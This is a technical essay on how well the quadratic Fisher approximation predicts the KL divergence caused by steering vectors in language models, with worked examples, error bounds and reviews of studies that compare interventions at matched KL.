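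The exact method also works better for weak interventions. The exact KL at each position shrinks with α², so the method's relative error stays roughly the same however weak the intervention is. When the KL for a response is small, the variance of the response's log-ratio is about twice the KL, so the standard deviation shrinks more slowly than the KL. Estimating the KL from log-ratios to within 10% (one standard error) therefore takes about 200/KL responses, or 20,000 when the KL is 0.01 nats.

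### The quadratic cost of a response

For small α, the KL at each position is about ½cₜα², where cₜ is the quadratic cost at that prefix. The chain rule then gives the cost of the response:

c = Σₜ E_p[cₜ]

The value of c is the same whether the prefixes come from the original or the changed model. The probability of any prefix changes roughly in proportion to α, and the KL at each position is proportional to α², so swapping one set of prefixes for the other changes the total only at order α³.

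In the example, suppose the intervention shifts the log-odds of "yes" against "no" in proportion to α, so that the 75% becomes 25% at α = 1. Then c after B is 0.905, and c for the whole response is 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.905 = 0.831.

| α | ½cα² | Forward KL, original's text | Reverse KL, changed model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00416 | 0.00429 | 0.00457 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.506 | 0.753 |

The approximation is 3% below the forward KL and 9% below the reverse KL at α = 0.1, and 18% and 45% below them, respectively, at α = 1.

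When steering is applied at an inner layer, the logits at position t depend on the vectors added there and at all earlier positions, because attention carries earlier activations forward. The resulting logit changes have to be summed before taking the variance. For example, if two steered positions each shift the logits at t by (−1, 1, 0), the combined shift is (−2, 2, 0), and its variance is 2.6. Adding the two separate variances would give only 1.3.

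Shafran and Geva isolate this effect by changing one activation and using a separate Jacobian for the logits at each later position. They stop after nine positions because the effect has levelled off by then for most concepts. In ordinary steering, the vector stays on throughout the response and keeps adding to the effect, so nine positions would not be enough to measure the total change.

### The gradient for a whole response

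Anyone who wants to adjust steering vectors so as to keep KL low needs its gradient, which gives the rate at which KL changes as each vector changes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* works this out for vectors added to the final vector, just before the unembedding matrix W. Each position t has its own vector uₜ, and K is the reverse KL for the response. The gradient of K with respect to uₜ splits exactly into two parts:

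∇K = E_q[Gₜ(uₜ)] uₜ + E_q[∇log q(yₜ) · Rₜ]

The Fisher term, on the left, is the direct effect on the prediction at position t. Gₜ(uₜ) is the pullback Fisher matrix, WᵀFW, computed with the steered probabilities instead of the original ones, which makes the formula exact at any strength.

The later-token term, on the right, covers the effect on the rest of the response. Rₜ is the sum of log q − log p over all positions after t, and ∇log q(yₜ) is the direction to move uₜ to make the sampled token more likely. If a token tends to lead to text to which the models assign different probabilities, making that token more likely raises K, even if nothing changes at the later positions.

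We can see both terms in the example by varying the strength at the first position only. At α = 1, the direct effect raises the reverse KL at a rate of 0.788 nats per unit of strength. The first token also becomes B more often, which adds 0.226 nats per unit through the second position, or 22% of the total. With both positions at α = 0.1, the later-token term is only about 2% of the total.

The paper's algorithm leaves out the later-token term because it is hard to estimate. The term multiplies a noisy log-ratio for the remaining text by a gradient that depends on a single sampled token, and estimating it requires new responses each time the vectors change. The algorithm also keeps the Fisher matrix fixed at Ḡₜ, the average of Gₜ at zero strength over text from the original model.

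### How much the error bound guarantees

The paper proves a limit on the error from these shortcuts:

‖∇K − Ḡₜuₜ‖ ≤ 3B³‖uₜ‖² + √V·B³‖uₜ‖ Σ_{s<t}‖u_s‖ + B³ Σ_{s>t}‖u_s‖²

V is the vocabulary size, and B is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. From left to right, the terms bound the errors from computing the Fisher matrix at zero strength, taking prefixes from the original model, and dropping the later-token term. Each term contains the product of two vector lengths, so halving every vector divides the bound by four but only halves Ḡₜuₜ. For weak enough steering, the frozen matrix therefore gives the right gradient to first order.

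"Weak enough" here means extremely weak. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 200-token response, with vectors of equal length ε at every position, the error bound at position 100 is about 31,400 B³ε², while the gradient Ḡₜuₜ is at most B²ε long. The error bound is smaller than the gradient only if Bε, the greatest possible length of the logit change, is below 0.00003. The KL per token is then less than a billionth of a nat.

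Most of that comes from the factor √V, which the proof doesn't need. The paper shows elsewhere that the KL at each position is at most ½‖Wuₜ‖², and combining this with Pinsker's inequality replaces √V with 1. The limit on Bε then rises to about 0.005. Even with this higher limit, the KL for the whole response can be at most about 0.0025 nats, whereas the paper's steering produced a summed KL of 47.5.

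So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the approximation is accurate at the strengths people use. It doesn't show that the approximation fails there either, because it allows for the worst case at every step. The real error may be far smaller, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

The guarantee also weakens with length. Two of the bound's three terms add up over other positions, so with equal vectors the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A response ten times as long needs vectors about a tenth as strong for the same guarantee. The paper states its result for a fixed length and notes that errors could build up over many rounds of optimization, which the bound doesn't cover. The proof also relies on steering at the final vector, where the vectors at earlier positions affect later predictions only by changing which tokens are chosen. At an inner layer, they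 would also act through attention and through the curvature of the remaining layers.

### Diffusion language models

The chain rule also applies, in much the same form, to diffusion language models, which have no left-to-right prefixes. Zhou and colleagues add up the KL over denoising steps, conditioning each step on the partly denoised text instead of a prefix. The steered and unsteered models start from the same fully masked text, so the starting point adds nothing to the KL. For weak steering, the quadratic approximations for the steps add up to ½Σcₜαₜ², where the steering strength αₜ can differ between steps.

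Strictly speaking, the average should be over partly denoised texts from the steered model. Zhou and colleagues instead use texts from the unsteered model, which are easier to obtain, and justify this with the same argument as for prefixes.

The total KL grows with the number of steps, as it does with length elsewhere. The models in the experiments took between 64 and 1,024 steps, so a KL of 0.01 nats per step would add up to between 0.64 and 10.24 nats. This total covers the whole path from masked to finished text, including differences between intermediate drafts that don't show up in the finished text. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the finished texts can't exceed this total, and it may be much smaller.

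## Testing how far the quadratic approximation holds

The quadratic formula, KL ≈ ½cα², becomes exact only as the strength α approaches zero. At any practical strength, it overestimates or underestimates the KL divergence. The softmax function causes part of this error even if the logits change in exact proportion to α. The layers between the intervention and the logits can add to the error because their response is usually not proportional to α. At high strengths, KL divergence grows only linearly with the logit shift, so the formula can be several times too high.

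The logits in the three-token example do change in proportion to α, so the table shows the softmax error alone.

| Strength | ½cα² | Exact forward KL at +α | Exact forward KL at −α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00325 | 0.00335 | 0.00315 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.396 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 2.925 | 2.924 | 1.151 |
| 5 | 8.13 | 5.89 | 2.14 |

The formula gives the same answer for α and −α, but the true values differ. At α = 1 the formula is 18% too low, and at α = −1 it is 41% too high.

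### The cubic term

At low strengths, most of the error comes from the cubic term of the Taylor series, which is 0.1α³ in the example. Its coefficient is a sixth of the third central moment of the logit changes, Σpᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)³, where d̄ is their average under p. Dividing 0.1α³ by the quadratic term, 0.325α², gives a relative error of about 0.31α, or 3% at α = 0.1 and 10% at α = 0.33.

The sign of the error depends on whether strengthening the intervention raises or lowers the variance of the logit changes. KL divergence is half a weighted average of this variance over strengths from zero to full, while the formula assumes the variance stays at its starting value. The formula is therefore too low for positive α, which raises the variance by making the first two tokens more equally likely, and too high for negative α, which lowers it by making the first token even more dominant.

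Steering is often used to make unlikely tokens more likely, so the quadratic formula will often underestimate the KL divergence it causes. The error is largest for very rare tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and an intervention raises only its logit. At a logit increase of 1, the formula is 30% too low. At an increase of 10, the token's probability reaches about 2.2% and the KL divergence is 0.022 nats, about 435 times the formula's estimate of 0.00005. If the intervention instead lowers the logit by 10, the formula gives more than five times the true KL divergence.

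### Why the formula is right at α = 3

At α = 3, the formula and the exact value agree to within 0.05%, but this is a coincidence. The variance starts at 0.65, rises to about 0.88 near α = 0.6 and falls to 0.06 by α = 3. Its weighted average over the whole range is almost exactly the starting value of 0.65, because the early excess and the later shortfall cancel.

The match disappears at nearby strengths, with the formula 14% too low at α = 2 and 18% too high at α = 4. Adding more terms of the Taylor series at α = 3 doesn't improve the estimate. The cubic term changes it from 2.925 to 5.625, the fourth-order term brings it to 4.933, and the fifth-order term brings it to 0.073. Agreement between predicted and measured KL at a single strength is therefore weak evidence that the approximation holds there.

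### Saturation

Once an intervention has moved nearly all the probability to one token, making it stronger changes the probabilities very little. The KL divergence keeps growing, but only because the other tokens become ever less likely. In the example, it approaches

KL ≈ 1.5α − 1.609

for large positive α. The slope, 1.5, is the second token's logit change minus the average change under p, and −1.609 is the logarithm of its original probability. At α = 5 this gives 5.891 nats, compared with an exact value of 5.894. At α = 20 the KL divergence is 28.4 nats, while the quadratic formula gives 130.

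For large negative α, the first token gets nearly all the probability instead, and the KL divergence grows by only 0.5 nats per unit of strength. The first token was already the most likely, so making it nearly certain changes the output less.

The ranking of two interventions by KL can also change as α grows. The Fisher quadratic form is 0.21 for raising only the first token's logit and 0.09 for raising only the third's. At α = 1, the first intervention produces more KL, 0.090 nats compared with 0.059. The two are nearly equal at α = 2, and by α = 5 the order has reversed, with 1.15 nats for the first token and 2.26 for the third.

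### Curvature in the later layers

In a real model, the logits usually don't change in proportion to α. In the earlier variation on the example, the second logit rises by α + α². The softmax still contributes 0.1α³ to the KL divergence, but the curved response adds another 0.3α³. The error for weak interventions is therefore about four times as large, although c is the same.

The two contributions can also cancel. If the second logit rose by α − α²/3, the cubic terms would sum to zero, and the formula would be more accurate than with proportional logits. So the sign rule for the softmax error doesn't reliably predict the sign of the total error in a real network.

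To separate the two sources, one can calculate KL in three ways at the same strength:

1. The quadratic formula gives ½cα².
2. Adding αJv to the original logits and applying the softmax gives the KL divergence for a network with no curvature.
3. Running the changed model gives the true KL divergence.

The gap between the first two values is the softmax error, and the gap between the last two is the error from the network's curvature. If the second logit rises by α + α², the three values at α = 1 are 0.325, 0.396 and 0.907 nats, so the softmax accounts for 0.071 nats of the total error and the curvature for 0.511. This calculation takes little extra work because computing c already gives Jv.

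At very high strengths, αv is much longer than the rest of the stream, so increasing α hardly changes the normalized vector. The logits therefore approach fixed values, and the KL divergence levels off instead of continuing to grow linearly.

### Limits based on the spread of logit changes

If the logits change in proportion to the intervention's strength α, the true KL divergence can be bounded above and below by multiples of ½cα². These bounds depend on the spread Δ, the difference between the largest and smallest entries of Jv. No token's logit change per unit of strength can differ from the average by more than Δ, so the variance of these changes can grow or shrink by at most a factor of e each time the strength increases by 1/Δ. Integrating this limit gives the bounds on the KL divergence.

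| αΔ | Lowest possible multiple | Highest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 3.57 |

In the example Δ is 2, so αΔ = 0.3 corresponds to α = 0.15. At that α, the exact KL divergence is 4.5% above the formula, well inside the guaranteed range. The rare token described above comes close to the upper limit, so the limit can't be much tighter without using the token probabilities. But in a large vocabulary, the spread may depend on two tokens with very low probability, which can make the guaranteed range much wider than necessary.

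The spread also determines where the full Taylor series is sure to converge. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, studies this question for training steps, again assuming that the logits change in proportion to the step. The sum of exponentials in the softmax is always positive for real strengths, but it can equal zero for some complex ones. The logarithm is undefined at those points, and a Taylor series around zero converges only as far as the nearest of them. Sao shows that this distance is at least

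π / Δ

KL divergence contains the same logarithm, so the result applies to it too. In the example, the guaranteed distance is 1.57 and the true distance is 1.82. Both are below 3, which explains why extra terms made the estimate worse at α = 3.

The quadratic term alone can be a poor approximation even where the series converges, because convergence only means that adding enough terms gives the right answer. At α = 1.57 the quadratic formula is 18% too low, and at α = −1.57 it is 71% too high. For the rare token, the series converges for logit changes up to about 14, but at a change of 10 the quadratic formula is too low by a factor of 435.

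Sao also trained six small networks and then tested single training steps of different sizes. All six kept their accuracy when the step was shorter than the guaranteed distance, and accuracy began to collapse beyond it. This supports the spread as a useful scale for softmax models. But the experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't test how closely ½cα² predicts the KL divergence that a steering vector causes.

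### A radius for the whole network

Wang and colleagues derive a critical radius that also covers the curvature of the layers. Suppose the error in the quadratic formula is at most C times the cube of the length of the change to the activation. The error is then at most a fraction η of the quadratic term if that length is no more than

ηm / (2C)

Here m is the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions considered. The bound on C must hold over the whole range of lengths.

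For a single direction of length 1, we can replace m with the direction's own quadratic coefficient c. In the example, c is 0.65 and C is roughly 0.1 for weak interventions, if we measure length by α. Allowing a 10% error then limits α to 0.325, close to the earlier estimate of 0.33.

Because the bound uses the smallest eigenvalue, a single radius covers both the least and most sensitive directions. If the condition number is 50 million, this radius is 50 million times shorter than the formula would give for the most sensitive direction with the same C. C is also hard to obtain for a large network because it must bound the third-order behaviour of all the later layers. The theorem is more useful for showing what determines the error than for choosing an intervention strength.

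Wang and colleagues say that they check the quadratic approximation on real models, but the experiments they refer to compare steering methods at equal changes in the target behaviour. Those experiments test whether the resulting directions are useful, not whether ½cα² matches the measured KL.

### Upper bounds on KL

Some results limit how large the KL divergence can be without saying how accurate the quadratic formula is. For a vector u added just before the unembedding matrix W, the bound used earlier is

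KL ≤ ½‖Wu‖²

The upper bound ½‖Wu‖² on the KL divergence holds at any strength because the variance of the logit changes can't exceed the sum of their squares. The variance also can't exceed half that sum, so ¼‖Wu‖² is an upper bound too. In the example at α = 1, the two bounds are 1 and 0.5 nats, and the true value is 0.396 nats.

Both bounds become very loose in a large vocabulary. If each of 100,000 logits moves up or down by 0.1, ½‖Wu‖² is 500 nats. The spread of the logit changes is only 0.2, however, and the variance of numbers within a range Δ is at most Δ²/4. This gives a different upper bound:

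KL ≤ α²Δ²/8

With αΔ = 0.2, the limit is 0.005 nats. At high strengths the bound KL ≤ αΔ is tighter, so KL grows at most linearly when the logit changes are proportional to α. For an intervention at an inner layer, the same bounds hold if αΔ stands for the spread of the actual logit changes at that strength. But measuring those changes requires running the changed model, and then one can calculate the KL divergence exactly instead.

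### Predicted and measured KL in four models

Shafran and Geva ran the most direct test on large models, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model they added 64 random unit vectors to the activations, at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and compared the measured KL divergence with ½cα². The prompts were ordinary sentence openings with neutral continuations. The main comparison was at 60% of the models' depth, and an appendix covers other layers.

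They found that the predicted KL closely tracked the measured KL in all four models, with similar results across layers. This is good evidence that the quadratic approximation separates directions with large effects from those with small ones. But they show the agreement in plots and don't report an average error or an intervention strength at which the prediction fails.

A small error would also be hard to see over this range, because the quadratic formula predicts that KL rises about 182,000-fold between strengths of 0.3 and 128. A prediction could be off by a factor of two at some strengths and still appear to follow the measurements closely. A table of the ratio of measured to predicted KL at each strength would be more useful to someone choosing a strength for an experiment.

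Using random directions probably made the test easier. At the same strength, the quadratic approximation predicts about 3.6 times as much KL for difference-in-means steering vectors as for random ones. Steering vectors should therefore reach the same KL at a little over half the strength, and the approximation should become inaccurate at a lower strength. They may also change particular logits consistently, which random vectors don't. Including them in the test would have made the result more convincing for steering.

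They also tested how well the quadratic approximation predicts changes at later positions, up to 16 tokens after the intervention, while keeping the text in between fixed. The error, measured as the distance from perfect agreement, generally fell with distance from the intervention, except in Qwen, where it rose slightly. If the error is in nats, this fall may not mean that the approximation became more accurate, because the KL divergence itself also fell sharply at later positions. An error of 0.01 nats is 10% of a KL divergence of 0.1 nats but 100% of one of 0.01 nats.

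### Do strong interventions promote rare tokens?

Another experiment by Shafran and Geva is relevant to the rare-token error. They steered the models with difference-in-means and random directions and recorded which tokens gained probability. An AI grader also scored the text's fluency, and the researchers put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

When average fluency was at least 0.8, about 94.5% of the gain went to the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely before the intervention. In Llama and Mistral, a much larger share of the gain went to other tokens at strengths of 10 and above, where fluency had fallen below 0.6. In the other two models, the gain still went mostly to the original 2.5%, even at high strengths.

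This suggests that steering in the fluent range rarely causes the most extreme errors, in which a nearly impossible token becomes common. However, 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, many of which will have very small probabilities, so the quadratic formula could still greatly underestimate the KL divergence when one of them gains a lot of probability. The remaining 5.5% of the gain could also include the token that matters most for safety.

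### Adding noise to activations

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) studies whether adding noise to stored activations can stop an attacker from recovering the user's text. Bell uses the quadratic approximation to predict how much the noise will change the model's output. If every activation entry receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the predicted average KL divergence is ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues of G. Doubling σ should therefore quadruple the KL, and a plot of log KL against log σ should be a straight line with slope 2.

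Noise is as likely to point in any direction as in its opposite, so the cubic terms cancel in the average KL and the first error comes from the fourth-order terms. For strong noise, softmax saturation should bring the log-log slope of KL against noise size down towards 1, and normalization could bring it lower still. One of Bell's noise designs produced an average output KL of 7.05 nats in Mistral-7B. At that size, saturation is likely to matter at many positions, so the quadratic formula may greatly overestimate the KL.

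A slope near 2 doesn't show that the computed c is right. If c were three times too high, the predicted line would be too high but would have the same slope. This matters for Bell's predictions, which rely on the empirical Fisher. Shafran and Geva's comparison avoids the problem because it tests the predicted size of the KL as well as its growth.

The two experiments also use different scales of strength. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of GPT-2 Small's 768 activation entries has a typical length of about 28, so noise at level 1 changes the activation much more than a direction of length 1 does at α = 1.

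### Removing part of an activation

Bell also removed large parts of the activation, which is well outside the range of the quadratic approximation. Bell split each activation into its component along the 128 most sensitive directions, as estimated from the gradients, and the remainder. Keeping only the remainder changed the output of Mistral-7B by 0.06 nats, while keeping only the sensitive component changed the output of the larger models by 5 to 10 nats.

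Deleting the sensitive component had by far the smaller effect. This doesn't contradict the values of c, because c measures sensitivity to a small change of a given length, and deleting the "insensitive" component, which covers thousands of dimensions, is a very large change. The quadratic approximation can predict a low KL divergence for changes along a direction even though the model needs the information stored along it.

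The pattern reversed in the GPT-2 models. For the largest models, Bell estimated the sensitive directions from only 200 examples. The exact set of directions was unstable when Bell split the examples in half. The results are still a clear reason to measure KL directly, as Bell does, when deleting or replacing activations, instead of extrapolating from c.

### Good directions despite inaccurate KL values

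The quadratic approximation can lead to a good choice of direction even when its KL values are inaccurate. If it underestimates KL by 20% for every direction, the direction with the lowest KL stays the same. If the errors differ slightly between directions, the choice will usually be only slightly worse, because KL changes slowly near its minimum.

The earlier two-entry activation, whose entries shift the logits by (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), shows this. Suppose the first entry must rise by 1 and we choose the second to minimize KL.

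| Choice of second entry | Change in second entry | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 0 | 0.396 |
| Minimize the quadratic formula | 0.862 | 0.263 |
| Minimize the exact KL | 0.691 | 0.254 |

The quadratic formula predicts a KL of 0.217 nats for the choice that minimizes the formula, 17% below the actual value. But that choice produces only 4% more KL than the best possible one. If the first entry has to rise by 2, the excess grows to 11%.

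Wang and colleagues studied the same question in a synthetic softmax model small enough that they could calculate the best direction exactly. They used three model sizes, with 300 cases each. For each size, the table gives the median ratio of the step length to their critical radius and the median cosine between the quadratic and exact directions.

| Model size | Step length relative to critical radius | Cosine with the best direction |
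|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1,183 | 0.997 |
| Small | 82 | 1.000 |
| Medium | 288 | 1.000 |

A cosine of 0.997 corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees, so the directions were nearly the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction remains useful far beyond the range where the KL value is accurate.

The results support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The formula is guaranteed to be accurate within their radius, but that doesn't mean it fails outside it. The radius is also very cautious because it depends on the least sensitive direction. The steps produced a target change of only 0.1, and their table doesn't compare predicted and exact KL values, so the KL formula may have been fairly accurate even at 1,183 times the radius.

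The synthetic study also doesn't show what happens in a trained transformer, where attention and normalization can change the best direction as the activation moves. Medians can hide individual cases where the direction was poor. Wang and colleagues' experiments on real models move the activation in up to 30 steps and update the direction along the way, so they rely less on the calculation at the starting point. Someone who computes c once and then applies a strong steering vector relies on that calculation for the whole move.

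### A check at the working strength

Researchers can test the quadratic approximation without computing G if they can vary the intervention's strength. They measure KL divergence at the intended strength, then at half that strength on the same text. If the approximation holds, the second value is a quarter of the first. Reversing the intervention's sign without changing its strength should give the same KL.

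| α | KL at α divided by KL at α/2 | KL at α divided by KL at −α | Error in ½cα² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.06 | 1.06 | 3% too low |
| 1 | 4.28 | 1.72 | 18% too low |
| 1.7 | 4.00 | 2.14 | 17% too low |
| 3 | 3.28 | 2.54 | Almost none |
| 5 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 38% too high |

For weak interventions, the ratio also gives a rough estimate of the approximation's error. If the error comes mainly from the cubic term, the relative error is about twice the ratio's percentage difference from 4. At α = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5% above 4, so the estimated error is about 3%, which matches the actual error.

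The row for α = 1.7 shows why halving only once isn't enough. The ratio is 4.00, but the formula is 17% too low. Halving again, from 0.85 to 0.425, reveals the problem by giving a ratio of 4.29. Reversing the sign also reveals it, because KL at −1.7 is less than half of KL at 1.7. At α = 3, the formula matches KL only by coincidence, and both tests show that the approximation has failed.

Reversing the sign isn't enough on its own either. If two tokens start with equal probabilities and an intervention shifts their logits by equal and opposite amounts, KL is the same for both signs at every strength. The quadratic formula still overestimates KL because the probabilities saturate, and halving α reveals the error.

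The average can hide errors at individual positions, so it is best to check both. Suppose the same intervention has the effect of α = 1 on one prompt and α = −1 on another. The average KL is 0.313 nats, so the prediction of 0.325 is only 4% too high on average, but it is 18% too low for one prompt and 41% too high for the other. The prediction may be accurate enough for setting an average KL, but it would be misleading for finding the prompt with the largest change.

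These measurements need enough numerical precision at the smaller strength, because rounding can also move the ratio away from 4. If KL falls to about a quarter each time the strength is halved, over two or three halvings, and positive and negative strengths give about the same KL, the formula is suitable for that text up to the starting strength. For whole responses, the check also has to include how changed text affects later tokens, because this effect can make the approximation fail at a lower strength.

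## Comparing interventions at the same KL divergence

Two steering vectors of the same length can change a model's output by very different amounts. If the vector with the larger effect on politeness also causes more KL divergence, we can't tell whether its direction is better or it just changes the output more overall. Scaling both vectors to the same KL budget, a fixed average KL divergence on the reference prompts, lets us compare their effects on politeness at the same overall change in output.

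In the three-token example, suppose the tokens have politeness scores of 0, 1 and 2, which average 0.4 under the original probabilities. At α = 0.3, the logit direction (−1, 1, 0) raises the average by 0.129, and (0, 0, 1) raises it by only 0.054. But the first direction also causes about seven times as much KL divergence (0.032 nats against 0.0044). When both are scaled to cause 0.01 nats, the second direction raises the average more, by 0.085 against 0.072.

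Matching the lengths of the logit shifts would still give the wrong ranking. Scaling the second shift to the length of the first raises its effect to 0.080, well below 0.129.

Researchers often test a steering vector against random vectors of the same length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, uses five random vectors for each steering vector. Shafran and Geva's measurements imply that, at equal length, the quadratic estimate of KL divergence is 3.6 times as large for a difference-in-means vector as for a random one. The random vector would therefore need to be about 1.9 times as long to match the difference-in-means vector's estimated KL divergence.

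### The effect at a fixed budget

Let s be a score for the behaviour, and let ∇s be its gradient, the rate at which s changes with each entry of the activation. For small α, the intervention changes the score by about α·vᵀ∇s and causes a KL divergence of about ½α²·vᵀGv. Setting the divergence equal to a budget κ gives α = √(2κ / vᵀGv), so the change in the score is

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀGv)

Doubling the length of v doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction does not depend on length. At a given KL budget, two vectors differ only in how well their directions align with the behaviour.

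When the behaviour score is an average of token scores, as politeness is here, the fraction equals the correlation between the logit changes and the token scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the token scores. In the example, the correlation is 0.75 for (−1, 1, 0) and 0.80 for (0, 0, 1), so the second direction increases politeness more at equal KL.

The effect grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so allowing four times as much divergence only doubles the effect. A plot of effect against the square root of KL should therefore start as a straight line, which is steeper for a better direction.

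G usually comes from neutral reference prompts and ∇s from prompts that test the behaviour. Equal KL on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disruption on other prompts, so KL is worth measuring on the behaviour prompts too.

### How to match two interventions

The quadratic cost gives a good first guess for each strength, and a short search on the exact KL divergence corrects it:

1. Fix the reference prompts, the number of response tokens to include and the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence.
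2. Choose the budget κ before looking at any behaviour results.
3. Start each intervention at α = √(2κ/c), where c is its average quadratic cost on those prompts.
4. Measure the exact KL divergence, multiply α by √(κ/KL), and repeat until the divergence is close enough to κ.
5. Freeze α and measure the behaviour on different prompts.

The table applies this to the two directions with κ = 0.01 nats.

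| | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost c | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Starting strength | 0.175 | 0.471 |
| Exact KL at the starting strength | 0.0105 | 0.0113 |
| Exact KL after one correction | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| Final strength | 0.171 | 0.444 |
| Final probabilities | (0.636, 0.256, 0.108) | (0.663, 0.189, 0.148) |
| Change in average politeness | 0.072 | 0.085 |

Both starting strengths are too high because the quadratic formula underestimates KL when an intervention promotes unlikely tokens. The overshoot is 5% for one direction and 13% for the other, so using the formula alone would have given the second direction a small advantage. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) sets its strength with this formula alone, which is reasonable for keeping a single intervention roughly within a KL limit, but comparing two interventions requires the correction.

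At higher budgets, multiplying by √(κ/KL) can overshoot. Bisecting between a strength below the budget and one above it is safer. Some interventions never reach the budget, because the KL divergence from an inner-layer intervention can level off as α grows. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) successfully matched 94.7% of the attempted controls. The failures have to be left out, so the remaining controls may not represent all the random directions.

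The search for a matching strength must not use the behaviour score. If a researcher tries several strengths within the KL tolerance and keeps the one with the best score, the steering vector gets an advantage that its controls don't have.

### When the choice of control matters

Matching KL makes little difference to the conclusion when a steering vector works much better than its controls, as in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Across 109 settings, steering vectors raised the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on its scale. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did random vectors matched to them on KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

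The choice between matching interventions by length and by KL divergence matters more for close comparisons. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of calculating the coefficients in a sparse autoencoder. It tested whether both sets of coefficients had the same effect when used to change the model's preference between "is" and "are". On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference between the effects was 0.181 logits when the second intervention was scaled to the same total length as the first, and 0.021 logits when it was scaled to the same KL divergence.

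The first intervention changed the preferred verb in 175 of those inputs. The second changed it in 164 of these 175 with matched lengths, and in all 175 with matched KL. A researcher who matched only the lengths might have concluded that the two sets of coefficients played different roles in the model.

However, Zhang and colleagues matched KL separately on each input, and they measured it on the same prediction they used to measure the preference between the verbs. If most of the KL divergence comes from "is" and "are", matching KL nearly guarantees that the effects will be equal. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and describe the method as a diagnostic.

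They also tried leaving the two answer tokens out of the KL calculation. Compared with no scaling, scaling to match these KL values still brought the effects closer together for "is" and "are", but it moved them further apart for "himself" and "herself". The good agreement in the main experiment may therefore depend partly on including the answer tokens.

Matching KL wasn't always the best method. On 24 inputs with "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at every token position left a difference of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for matching KL and 0.085 for matching total length. The two interventions pointed in nearly the same direction but distributed their strength differently across positions, which a single scaling factor can't correct. The sample was small, and the result has no confidence interval.

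Researchers often reuse probes, which detect a concept, as steering vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares probes with difference-in-means vectors at equal KL on neutral text. For truthfulness, the best probes had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference-in-means vectors. Equal KL means the gap was not just due to the difference-in-means vectors disturbing neutral text more. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference-in-means vectors.

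### SteerCheck's 960 controls

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran the most thorough comparison of this kind in *STEERCHECK*. They tested a difference-in-means vector meant to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) in Qwen3-14B, and checked whether other directions could have the same effect at equal KL.

They built 960 control directions, 320 in each of three families:

- Isotropic controls point in completely random directions.
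- PCA controls are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized controls use the same pairs of examples as the steering vector, but flip the sign of each pair's activation difference at random before averaging.

Luo and colleagues set the strength of every direction so that its KL divergence on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. They used only those prompts to search for the strengths, and they fixed the statistical tests before seeing the results.

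The behaviour score was the gap between the logits of two possible answers, averaged over 128 questions. The steering vector raised it by 4.23.

| Controls | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the vector | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Passing required a p-value below 0.01. The vector passed against the isotropic and PCA controls but failed against the sign-randomized ones, where it could pass only if at most two controls beat it.

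A second test covered the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so the vector pushed the model clearly the wrong way on at least seven questions. The vector didn't beat any of the three families on this measure. Luo and colleagues say they don't know how often this test would detect a real advantage, so the result is weak evidence that the vector has none.

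### Controls that resemble the steering vector

The sign-randomized controls were harder to beat partly because many of them were similar to the steering vector. About a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Because these four were nearly the same as the steering vector, their better results don't show that it has nothing to do with sycophancy.

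This similarity comes from how the controls are built. If the pairs' activation differences share a strong common direction, randomly flipping their signs rarely cancels it completely. The average becomes shorter, but matching KL scales it back up, including what remains of the common direction. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the common part and the rest shrink at the same rate.

Luo and colleagues show how to estimate the spread of these cosines without running the model, from the fraction of each pair's difference that lies along the average direction. For this vector, the estimate was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. For isotropic controls it was only 0.014, so using them compares the vector only with directions almost perpendicular to it.

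Effect and cosine had a rank correlation of 0.94 across the sign-randomized controls. Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls to show how the effect changed with cosine.

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Share of the vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 to the steering vector had almost three-quarters of its effect. The steering vector is therefore much better than a typical random direction, but many quite different directions work nearly as well. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, and it mixes three families that differ in other ways too.

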